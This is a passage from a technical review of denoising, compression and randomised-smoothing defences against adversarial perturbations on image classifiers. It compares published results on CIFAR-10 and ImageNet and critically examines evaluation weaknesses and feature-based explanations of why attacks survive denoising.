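These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.25, which is about 1/255 per pixel value if spread evenly:

| Defence | No attack | PGD, defence ignored | PGD through the defence | Carlini-Wagner, defence ignored | Carlini-Wagner through the defence |
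|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 39.5% | – | 6.3% | – |
| Denoising autoencoder | 88.6% | 85.9% | 57.0% | 87.8% | 7.4% |
| Cascade | 84.7% | 83.9% | 62.0% | 84.3% | 9.0% |
| Hidden layer | 83.3% | 82.2% | 55.3% | 82.8% | 9.8% |
| Encoder trained on clean images only | 84.7% | 83.7% | 57.3% | 84.3% | 8.9% |

Surprisingly, the encoder in the last row, which was trained without adversarial images, did as well as the cascade against attackers who ignored the defence. Most of the protection in those tests therefore seems to come from the narrow layer. The plain denoising autoencoder beat both combinations in the same tests, because reducing the image lowered clean accuracy by about four points and added no extra protection.

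If the narrow layer matters most, a faster way of discarding detail might work nearly as well. Le (2022), in *Emulated Autoencoder*, shrank each image and enlarged it again by interpolation. On attacked images, this averaged 85% of the performance of a variational autoencoder, the strongest denoiser in the comparison, and took 0.8% of the time. Its speed makes it attractive for a device that has to clean every image it sends.

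### Small pixel errors and wrong labels

A denoiser can bring an image closer to the clean picture without making the classifier more likely to label it correctly. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) showed this with two denoisers for ImageNet photographs. Both learned from the same 210,000 attacked images by minimising the sum of absolute differences between the denoised picture and the clean one. One was an ordinary autoencoder and the other was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail around the network's narrow layer. The U-Net estimates the perturbation and subtracts it instead of redrawing the picture.

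| Denoiser | Clean accuracy | Pixel error, 4/255 | Accuracy, 4/255 | Pixel error, 16/255 | Accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 58.3% | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-Net | 75.3% | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-Net removed 62% of the pixel error at 16/255, but accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder more than tripled the accuracy at 4/255, even though it doubled the pixel error.

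The pixel loss measures the size of the remaining errors but not their direction. In the weighted-sum classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, with 150,528 pixel values and weights of similar size, errors that all point in the attacker's direction move the score about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as random errors of the same size. The U-Net tends to remove a fixed part of the perturbation and leave the rest pointing the same way. The autoencoder's blurring causes larger errors, but their direction presumably has little to do with the attack.

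Deep networks amplify the adversarial perturbation that remains after denoising. Liao and colleagues ran 30 denoised images through the classifier and measured how far each layer's response was from its response to the clean image. The difference started small and grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was nearly as large as for adversarial images that had not been denoised, and much larger than for images with random noise.

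### Matching the classifier's response

The remedy of Liao and colleagues was to keep the U-Net and change what it minimises:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Here x is the clean image, x̂ is the denoised one and f_l is the classifier's response at layer l. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the denoiser is trained. In one version, l is the last convolutional layer, which holds features. In another, it is the layer of scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities. A third version trains the denoiser to minimise the ordinary classification loss, which requires the correct labels.

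| What the denoiser matches | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, attack computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

Changing the loss raised accuracy at a budget of 16/255 from 13.8% to 69.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images by half a point. The denoiser also generalized well to unseen classes and to a different classifier. One trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes reached 65.7% on the other 250 at the same budget. Another, trained with the Inception v3 classifier, worked nearly as well in front of a ResNet as a denoiser trained for that ResNet. An ensemble of four such denoisers and classifiers won a defence competition with 107 teams in 2017.

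Liao and colleagues call the attacks in the middle columns "white-box", but they concede in a footnote that these attacks ignore the denoiser, which makes them black-box under the definitions in *Keep It Real*. When Athalye and Carlini took the denoiser into account, they reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% with existing techniques.

The guided denoiser has another drawback in pipelines that compress the picture after cleaning it, because its output contains more pixel noise than the attacked input. It overcorrects the perturbation and adds other changes that favour the right label. Such noise usually takes extra bits to encode, so on a split network's device the denoiser could restore the right label but enlarge the data. Liao and colleagues did not measure this, though Bychkov and colleagues later saw some trained purifiers raise the bit rate.

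Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring*, took up the version trained on labels and added a second network. Their denoiser I minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} = -\sum \log p_y\left(I(x)\right)$$

where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The training images x include attacked pictures and clean ones with Gaussian noise. The noisy clean pictures are there to keep the denoiser from specialising in strong attacks.

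Some denoised pictures still get the wrong label, including clean ones that the denoiser has damaged. The second network, the feature restorer F, sits inside the classifier, after the layers that extract features and before the ones that choose the label. Its training mixes the features h of a correctly classified picture with the features h̃ of a misclassified picture from the same class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FR}} = -\sum \log p_y\left(F(\alpha h + (1-\alpha)\tilde{h})\right)$$

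The share α is a random number between 0 and 1, so the restorer is trained on features ranging from intact to badly damaged. Li and colleagues present this as convex hull optimisation and prove that every mixture lies inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the features. That is true of any weighted average and does not establish which label the restored features will get, so the case for the restorer has to rest on the experiments.

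On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 73.1% with the defence and 74.2% without it. Against an iterative FGSM attack at 16/255 that the paper classes as black-box, the defence raised accuracy from 36.7% to 67.9%. On two small-image data sets, adding the restorer raised accuracy by 0.4 to 16.8 points over the denoiser alone.

In that test, the denoiser's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one of the attacks rose from 86.7% to 90.5% and then 92.2% as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. This is worrying because a larger budget gives the attacker strictly more options, so accuracy that rises with it usually means that something is wrong with the attack. Li and colleagues count the rise as a strength. Liao and colleagues mention a possible cause called label leaking, in which a perturbation computed from the correct label carries information about that label. A denoiser trained on labels could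 learn to use that information. Their own label-trained version shows a slight form of the same pattern, with higher accuracy on images attacked at 4/255 (75.8%) than on clean ones (74.9%). If label leaking explains these results, part of the accuracy would disappear against attacks whose perturbations carry different patterns.

The restorer works on features, so in a split network it could run on the server, though it would save no bandwidth there.

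### Twelve bits per pixel

Guided denoisers need many adversarial images for training. Jia, Wei and colleagues (2018) avoided this need in *ComDefend* by training a compressor only on clean images, hoping that its compressed representation would have too little capacity to retain a perturbation.

Their first network, ComCNN, reads an image with 24 bits per pixel and outputs 12 numbers for each pixel. A sigmoid function squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and rounding turns it into a single bit. The second network, RecCNN, rebuilds the picture from these 12 bits per pixel. Both learn together by minimising

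$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum \lVert \text{Rec}(\text{Com}(x)+\varphi) - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \text{Com}(x) \rVert^2$$

where N is the number of images, φ is random Gaussian noise and λ weights a penalty on large codes. (The formula leaves out the sigmoid, which comes after the noise.)

Without the noise, ComCNN could store information in values between 0 and 1, such as 0.60, and rounding would then destroy the picture. Jia and colleagues set the noise's variance to 20, a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the network outputs 0.4, the sigmoid turns it into 0.60, but noise of one standard deviation changes that to 0.99 or 0.02, so RecCNN can't use the value. If the network outputs 15, the result stays above 0.999 either way. Training therefore pushes the outputs far from zero, where the sigmoid gives almost exactly 0 or 1 and rounding does no harm.

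The penalty matters much less. Jia and colleagues intend it to produce more zeros in the code, but the formula as written pulls the outputs towards the middle of the sigmoid's range, which counteracts the effect of the noise. With their chosen weight of 0.0001, clean accuracy averaged 90.6% over the noise levels they tried, compared with 90.4% without the penalty.

They chose 12 bits because that setting gave the best reconstructions of the five they tried:

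| Bits per pixel | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 31.01 dB | 31.01 dB | 31.78 dB | 28.77 dB | 30.95 dB |

A network with 14 bits could ignore two of them and match one with 12, so the dip at 14 probably reflects chance variation in training. The choice also had nothing to do with robustness. Eight bits gave nearly the same picture quality and would have left less room for a perturbation, but Jia and colleagues report no attacks at that setting.

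On CIFAR-10, with an unchanged ResNet-50 behind the compressor, clean accuracy dropped only from 92% to 91%. The attacks appear to have ignored the compressor:

| Attack | No defence, 8/255 | ComDefend, 2/255 | ComDefend, 8/255 | ComDefend, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20% | 86% | 84% | 83% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0% | 78% | 41% | 34% |
| DeepFool | 1% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 89% | 87% | 87% |

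As in the JPEG tests, the small perturbations of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were easy to undo. Iterative FGSM uses much more of its perturbation budget, and at 8/255 it reduced accuracy to 41%. Retraining the classifier on reconstructed images raised accuracy only to 47%.

ComDefend did less well on ImageNet. With a ResNet-101, it lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 67%, and accuracy against iterative FGSM at 8/255 was 12%. In the same test, the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues reached 36% against the attack but only 54% on clean images. It had lowered clean accuracy by half a point in its own paper, so Jia and colleagues may have used a denoiser that did not suit the classifier. ComDefend took 1.2 seconds per image and the guided denoiser took 2.7.

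ComDefend is a poor way to save bandwidth. At 12 bits per pixel, a 224 by 224 pixel picture takes about 75 KB, nearly eight times as much as the split ResNet-50 with the hyperprior sends. Unlike the learned codecs, however, ComDefend uses exactly the same number of bits for every picture, so a size attack cannot make the code longer. Adding an entropy coder would shorten the average code but make size attacks possible.

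### Compressing and restoring several times

Strong JPEG compression leaves artefacts that confuse the classifier. In *(Compress and Restore)N*, Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues therefore follow each compression with a generative adversarial network that removes the artefacts. Its generator learns to repair pictures so that a second network, trained at the same time, cannot tell them from real ones. Training requires only clean photographs and their JPEG versions, not adversarial images.

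The defence picks a random JPEG quality between 20 and 60, compresses the picture, and repairs it with whichever of three generators was trained at the closest quality (20, 40 or 60). It does this three times, with a new random quality each time, and then classifies the result.

Ferrari and colleagues built the defence one part at a time and attacked each version with knowledge of the defence. As in Zhang and Gao's white-box tests, the attacker treats JPEG as the identity function when computing gradients. Running plain JPEG three times gave no more protection than running it once, because JPEG hardly changes an image it has already compressed. Three rounds of compression and repair at a fixed quality of 40 reached about 25% at 8/255. Random qualities with matching generators reached 80.3% on the same 200 images.

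The main tests used 1,000 images, all of which the classifier labelled correctly before any attack or defence. Every starting accuracy is therefore 100%, and these figures are not comparable with accuracies on ordinary test sets. The defence kept 98.8% of the clean images correct. Against attackers with access to the generators and the ResNet-50 classifier, the results were:

| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
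|---|---|---|
| JPEG treated as the identity | 86.5% | 60.1% |
| JPEG and generators both treated as the identity | 89.2% | 66.3% |
| JPEG treated as the identity, gradients averaged over 10 runs | 91.4% | 77.7% |
| The same averaging, with quality fixed at 40 | 31.7% | 8.9% |

They also ran DeepFool, which left 88.8% of the labels correct, and Carlini-Wagner, which left at least 96%. Two attacks that need no gradients, NAttack and Square Attack, left between 94% and 98% correct.

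The third row is a reason to doubt the others. Averaging the gradient over several random runs is the standard way to attack a random defence and should make the attack stronger, but here the attack became weaker. Ferrari and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker cannot average over several generators. It could equally mean that ten runs per step were too few to get a steady gradient, in which case an attacker who used more runs would do better. Researchers also dispute how much protection repeated compression gives. The comparison with fixed quality shows only that nearly all the measured robustness comes from the randomness.

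The defence runs JPEG and a generator three times per picture, and Ferrari and colleagues give no timings or file sizes.

### A vote that comes with a guarantee

All the robust accuracies so far are only upper bounds. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, offer a lower bound that holds against every attack of limited size. They build on randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. Ordinary classifiers cope badly with strong noise, so Salman and colleagues put a trained denoiser D in front of the classifier f:

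$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\left[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\right], \quad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The formula says that g returns the label c that f gives most often when every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

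$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a probability of 0.9 into 1.28 and a probability of 0.1 into −1.28. With σ = 0.25 and those two probabilities, R is 0.32.

The guarantee works because a small perturbation only slightly shifts the wide distribution of noisy copies. The shifted distribution mostly overlaps the original, so the share of copies given each label cannot change much, whatever direction the attacker chooses. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, which is much easier and better understood than recognising adversarial perturbations.

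Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound. The sample size limits the radius. If all of 100 copies get the same label and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the lower bound on p_A is 0.933. With σ = 0.25, the radius is then at most 0.375, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. Larger radii need more copies or stronger noise.

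Salman and colleagues compared two losses for the denoiser, and the difference between pixels and labels came up again. One was the squared pixel error. The other, the stability loss, pushes the classifier to give a noisy, denoised picture the label that it gives the clean one:

$$L_{\text{Stab}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{CE}}\left(F(D(x+\delta)),\, f(x)\right)\right]$$

F gives the classifier's probabilities, and ℓ_CE is the cross-entropy loss. On ImageNet, the denoiser was trained first on pixels and then on stability. Its output images had strange artefacts, but this training gave better guarantees than training on pixels alone.

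Certified accuracy is the share of images that get the correct label with a guarantee at the given radius. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet it was:

| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser trained with other classifiers | Denoiser trained with this classifier | Classifier retrained on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 19% | 20% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
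| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

Salman and colleagues label the two middle columns "black-box" and "white-box" according to what the *defender* knows about the classifier. The two columns are similar, which is good news for anyone who uses a classifier over the internet and cannot see inside it. Salman and colleagues certified four commercial services in this way. However, clean accuracy suffers. It was 60% at the setting for radius 0.5 and 38% at the setting for radius 1.0 with the denoiser trained with this classifier.

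The radii are also small compared with the perturbations in the other attacks. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 6.1, about twelve times the radius of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about a third of 1/255. The guarantee also covers larger changes if they affect only a few pixels, but it doesn't cover most attacks at 4/255.

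The smoothing formula also covers only the label and doesn't limit how many bits a codec would spend on the picture. Smoothing would be impractical for a split network, because the device would have to send every noisy copy through the head. Even if denoising brought every copy back to the size of a clean picture, 100 copies at 9.62 KB each would total nearly a megabyte.

Later versions of the method use diffusion models, which learn to remove Gaussian noise of any strength, so defenders don't need to train a new denoiser for each σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the procedure. A diffusion model's training images have the form √ᾱ·x + √(1−ᾱ)·noise, where ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the time step increases. The defender picks the time step at which the ratio of noise to picture matches σ, multiplies the noisy copy by √ᾱ, and passes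 the result to the model. With σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, that is the step where ᾱ = 0.8. Denoising each copy step by step from there takes time proportional to the number of steps.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still treats diffusion denoisers as the state of the art and builds its classifiers on them. More denoising is not always better. Extra denoising steps made predictions more random in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Taking five votes for each noisy copy instead of one reduced this randomness and raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting favors the label that already wins most often, so it helps on easy pictures and hurts on those where the correct label wins only occasionally.

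### Purifying what the receiver gets

Diffusion models can also clean the compressed representation instead of the picture. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) does this for images sent over a radio link. It uses joint source-channel coding, in which a network turns the picture into radio symbols without first producing a bit string. The number of symbols is fixed in advance, so a size attack cannot enlarge the output here either, and an attacker can only damage what the symbols convey.

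Two vision transformers (networks that relate distant parts of an image to each other) encode the same image, and each gets half of the symbols. Before sending, a small network in each branch drops the components that attacks exploited most during training. The receiver combines the two halves, giving more weight to the one it estimates to be more reliable. It then estimates how degraded the signal is, adds a matching amount of noise, and removes the noise with a diffusion model. Finally, a decoder rebuilds the image and a fixed classifier labels it.

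Training minimises a single sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{twin}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sev}} + \lambda_5 \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared pixel error, measured against the clean picture even when the input carries an attack.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}$ is the classification loss on the rebuilt picture.
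- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{twin}}$ makes matching components of the two branches agree and discourages other overlap.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$ penalises keeping the components that attacks exploit.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sev}}$ trains the estimate of the damage.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$ trains the diffusion model.

The first two terms combine the pixel loss and the label loss that Liao and colleagues had set against each other.

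Fallahreyhani and colleagues tested the system in simulation on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Against PGD with 20 steps, accuracy was up to 38 points higher than without a defence. It was up to 13 points higher than with the better of two other defences, adversarial training (which trains the system on attacked pictures) and a diffusion purifier on its own. PSNR improved by up to 9.5 dB under PGD, and by up to 10.8 dB when the attacker instead broadcast a disruptive radio signal. These are the largest gains across a range of conditions, so typical gains are smaller.

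The receiver estimates damage from how much the two received halves disagree, how evenly it weights them, and the channel's ordinary noise level. This works well when interference hits one half harder than the other, but a perturbation in the image itself reaches both encoders, and training rewards the branches for agreeing. An attacker who shifted both halves in the same direction might therefore cause little disagreement, and the receiver would then purify too lightly. Fallahreyhani and colleagues leave attacks on the individual parts of their system to future work.

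## Why removing most of a perturbation can leave the label wrong

Every denoiser described so far relies on some difference between the perturbation and the object. JPEG and total variation denoising separate the two by frequency, on the assumption that the perturbation is mainly fine detail. Zhang and colleagues' mask separates them by position, and trained denoisers separate them by learned features. None of these methods separates them completely, so part of the perturbation survives. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much harm the surviving part does.

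### Deleting part of a known perturbation

A real denoiser has only the attacked image to work with, and it damages the picture while cleaning it. Niu and colleagues avoided both problems by assuming they knew the perturbation exactly. They deleted part of it, left the underlying picture untouched and classified the result with an unchanged ResNet-152. They tested 10,000 ImageNet images, and the network's clean accuracy was 79%. They generated the perturbations with FGSM and PGD, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

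They deleted random shares of the perturbation from the image itself and from the output of an encoder modelled on ComDefend. In the encoder output, the perturbation is the difference between the encoded attacked image and the encoded clean one.

| Where they deleted | Attack | Share deleted | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | FGSM, 4/255 and 8/255 | 50% | Almost unchanged |
| Image | FGSM, 8/255 | 80% | 17%, up from 11% |
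| Image | FGSM, 1/255 | 80% | About 50% |
| Encoder output | PGD | 25% | Almost unchanged |
| Encoder output | PGD | 75% | About 48% |
| Encoder output | FGSM, 2/255 | 80% | Up by about 26 points |

Deleting whole patches of the perturbation did not help either. Gaussian noise had no obvious effect on accuracy at any share, so the harm comes from the direction of the changes.

A simple calculation comes close to the 17%, though Niu and colleagues found these results surprising. In a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, deleting 80% of an FGSM perturbation at random leaves about a fifth of its effect on the score. At a budget of 8/255, that is the effect of a full perturbation at 1.6/255. In another of their tests, FGSM with no defence lowered the same network's accuracy to 16% at 1/255 and 11% at 2/255. A perturbation at 8/255 is therefore far stronger than the attack needs, and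 a denoiser must remove all the excess before any labels recover.

The frequency test splits each PGD perturbation into four bands with a wavelet transform. The coarse band is roughly a half-size copy of the perturbation, and the other three hold horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Each band has a quarter of the coefficients.

| Deleted from the perturbation | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
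|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse band | 18% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Horizontal detail | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Vertical detail | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diagonal detail | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything except diagonal detail | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that a defence has to treat low and high frequencies together. Filters that target only the finest detail also look weak in the table. Deleting the coarse band helped more than deleting any other single band, and the diagonal detail alone lowered accuracy by only seven to nine points. An attack aimed only at diagonal detail might do more damage than this, since PGD spread its perturbation over all four bands.

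Newer measurements, such as those in *MANI-Pure* (2025) for several common attacks, still show that perturbations change high frequencies most. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, found that the damage grows with frequency in both amplitude (how strong each wave pattern is) and phase (where its crests fall). This is compatible with the deletion experiment, because a small change to coarse structure can affect the label more than a large change to fine detail. They also found that attacks disturb the phase at every frequency, so copying the attacked image's phases would preserve part of the perturbation. Their purifier therefore copies the attacked image's low-frequency amplitudes but lets the phases differ from the attacked ones within a set range.

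The deletion results are not an upper bound on the accuracy denoising can reach. On 1,000 images, ordinary JPEG compression gave 27% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, while exactly deleting any single band gave at most 2%. JPEG rounds all the bands, and the rounding errors can also disrupt the part of the perturbation that remains. The blurring autoencoder that Liao and colleagues tested raised accuracy in much the same way, even though it increased the pixel error.

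### How small the remainder has to be

A more recent experiment on diffusion purifiers supports the explanation that attacks are stronger than they need to be. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, first found that purification moves attacked images farther from the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64 because the purifier redraws details according to its own random noise.

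They then fixed that noise, so that every version of an image went through exactly the same process. Under this condition the purifier pulled nearby images together. They measured how much of a small random perturbation's length survived, and then ran PGD at 8/255 against the purifier and classifier together, with the same fixed noise:

| Purifier | Length remaining | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
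|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse steps only | 19.5% | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDPM (the standard procedure) | 23.1% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDIM (no random noise) | 28.1% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Liu and Wei made the predictions without attacking the purifier. For each purified clean image, they found the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. They then counted the images for which this minimum was larger than what would remain of a full-budget attack after purification.

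DDPM removed 77% of a perturbation's length, and the classifier still got about three quarters of the attacked images wrong. Clean accuracy was about 86%. Accuracy also fell steeply as more of the perturbation remained, and was 24 points lower with 28% of the length left than with 20%.

According to their analysis, diffusion models mainly shrink changes that make an image look unnatural and largely preserve changes that turn one natural-looking image into another. Dziugaite and colleagues' geometric argument for JPEG also didn't account for this second kind of change.

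### Compressing each frequency band differently

Niu and colleagues propose a network that processes coarse and fine detail separately. Convolutional layers turn the image into 32 feature maps, and a wavelet transform splits these into the same four bands. The network reduces the three detail bands to a sixth of their channels, then expands them again. It shrinks the coarse band in width and height instead, because reducing its channels would lose too much of the image's content. The inverse transform and a final layer then produce a cleaned image for the unchanged classifier.

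As in ComDefend, noise during training pushes the squeezed values towards two extremes, here −1 and 1, so they can carry little of a faint perturbation. Training used only 400 clean ImageNet photographs and minimised the absolute pixel error. The method produces no bit stream, so "compression" again means representing the image with fewer numbers.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, accuracy against PGD was:

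| Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | 75.1% | 63.7% | 56.0% | 45.5% | 27.1% |
| Feature Distillation | 75.1% | 61.8% | 52.2% | 38.9% | 19.6% |
| Pixel Deflection | 74.9% | 51.1% | 35.3% | 19.2% | 7.1% |
| Band-adaptive compression | 70% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 53.7% |

The 65.7% that Niu and colleagues highlight applies only to the smallest perturbation budget, where their method beat JPEG by two points but had clean accuracy five points lower. The method's advantage over JPEG is much larger at 8/255. Leaving the coarse band uncompressed lowered accuracy at 4/255 by 17.9 points, and leaving all three detail bands uncompressed lowered it by 23.5, so compressing both parts improves accuracy.

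These attacks appear to have targeted the classifier alone. A separate test gave the attacker full access to the defence but required one particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is much harder than producing any wrong label. After 50 steps, the attack succeeded on 3.3% of images. With 100 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as the 59.0% in the table.

Full access made suspiciously little difference. Squeezed values near −1 or 1 lie where the network's tanh function is almost flat, so very little gradient passes through the detail bands. The coarse band avoids that function, but gradient masking may still have weakened the attack. Later results add to the doubt. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports a record of 44.23% for a diffusion purifier on ImageNet at 4/255, against a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. The 2020 score is 14 points higher and came from a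 small network trained on 400 photographs, so an easier test is a likelier explanation than a better defence.

### The directions that fool a network also classify

Better engineering might leave less of the perturbation behind, but Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that there is a limit, because the attacker uses the same patterns as the classifier.

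They treat a pattern of pixel changes as a direction in the space of all images. To find the directions that matter, they looked for those along which the boundaries between classes curve most sharply, averaged over many images. Adding more of one such pattern, a faint diamond striping, made a network call almost any CIFAR-10 picture a frog. The effect barely depended on the picture, so the score for a class c is roughly a sum:

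$$F_c(x) \approx G(x_d) + H(x_{\perp})$$

Here $x_d$ is the amount of the pattern in image x, $x_{\perp}$ is the rest of the image, and G and H are functions. The network responds to $x_d$ the same way whether the pattern came from the photograph or from an attacker.

Jetley and colleagues found that networks often kept most of their accuracy when the images retained only a fairly small number of the sharply curved directions. The flattest directions contributed little. They also found that adversarial perturbations were concentrated in the same directions that were useful for classification. A defence therefore loses accuracy if it discards these directions, but keeping some of them leaves the attacker something to use.

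They illustrated this with downsampling, a simple kind of compression. They shrank 2,000 ImageNet images, enlarged them back to 227 by 227 pixels and classified them with AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. DeepFool had computed the perturbations without the resizing. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, and the last four columns show it for perturbations multiplied by 1, 2, 5 and 10:

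| Width after shrinking | Clean accuracy | × 1 | × 2 | × 5 | × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 58.4% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 120 | 51.8% | 36.2% | 49.8% | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

In the first of these columns, mild downsampling cuts the fooling rate to a third and lowers accuracy by two points, but doubling the perturbation brings the rate back to 77%. The original perturbations had a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 on the 0 to 255 scale, so even ten times as much is a faint change.

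At a width of 200, most of the perturbations failed even though they kept 83% of their length. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, FGSM at 8/255 kept only a fifth of its changes and still worked on most images. DeepFool only just crosses the nearest boundary, so losing even a small part of its perturbation can make it fail. Success against DeepFool, as in the JPEG and ComDefend tests, is therefore weak evidence of success against stronger attacks.

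Shrinking the images further raises the fooling rate for the original perturbations. Downsampling presumably changes some labels by itself, since accuracy on clean images also drops. Jetley and colleagues also computed new perturbations using only the directions that survive shrinking to 100 or 120 pixels, and report that these attacks were as effective as before.

The argument applies to networks as they are normally trained. It doesn't rule out a network that classifies by other patterns, although such a network may be less accurate.

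### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why training leads networks to such fragile patterns. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = 1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

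It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and inf takes the worst case over that set. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so the network learns non-robust features as well as robust ones.

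To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 training images until a classifier gave each one a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. The images would look mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on them classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, with every cat labelled a deer, every deer a dog, and so on, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of test images correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their labels.

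Some patterns that look like noise are therefore evidence about the label. A denoiser that removes all such patterns also removes them from clean images, where the classifier was using them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns entangled with the ones that robust features use, which would make it even harder to separate noise from evidence.

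Two studies from 2026 repeated the relabelling experiment. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe et al., 2026) used five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on the fragile features reached 59% accuracy on tissue images (chance is 11%) and 82% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%). Adversarial training, which discourages the use of fragile features, lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. But on four of the five sets it raised accuracy on images degraded by corruptions such as noise, blur and JPEG compression, from 28% to 61% in the case of retinal scans. A pipeline that compresses its images heavily might therefore lose less by giving up fragile features than the drop in clean accuracy suggests.

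Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10 but found that fragile features don't explain every attack. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, and counted a perturbation as a "bug" of the attacked network if it hardly affected the copies. By their loosest threshold, 64% of successful attacks at 1/255 were bugs, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases.

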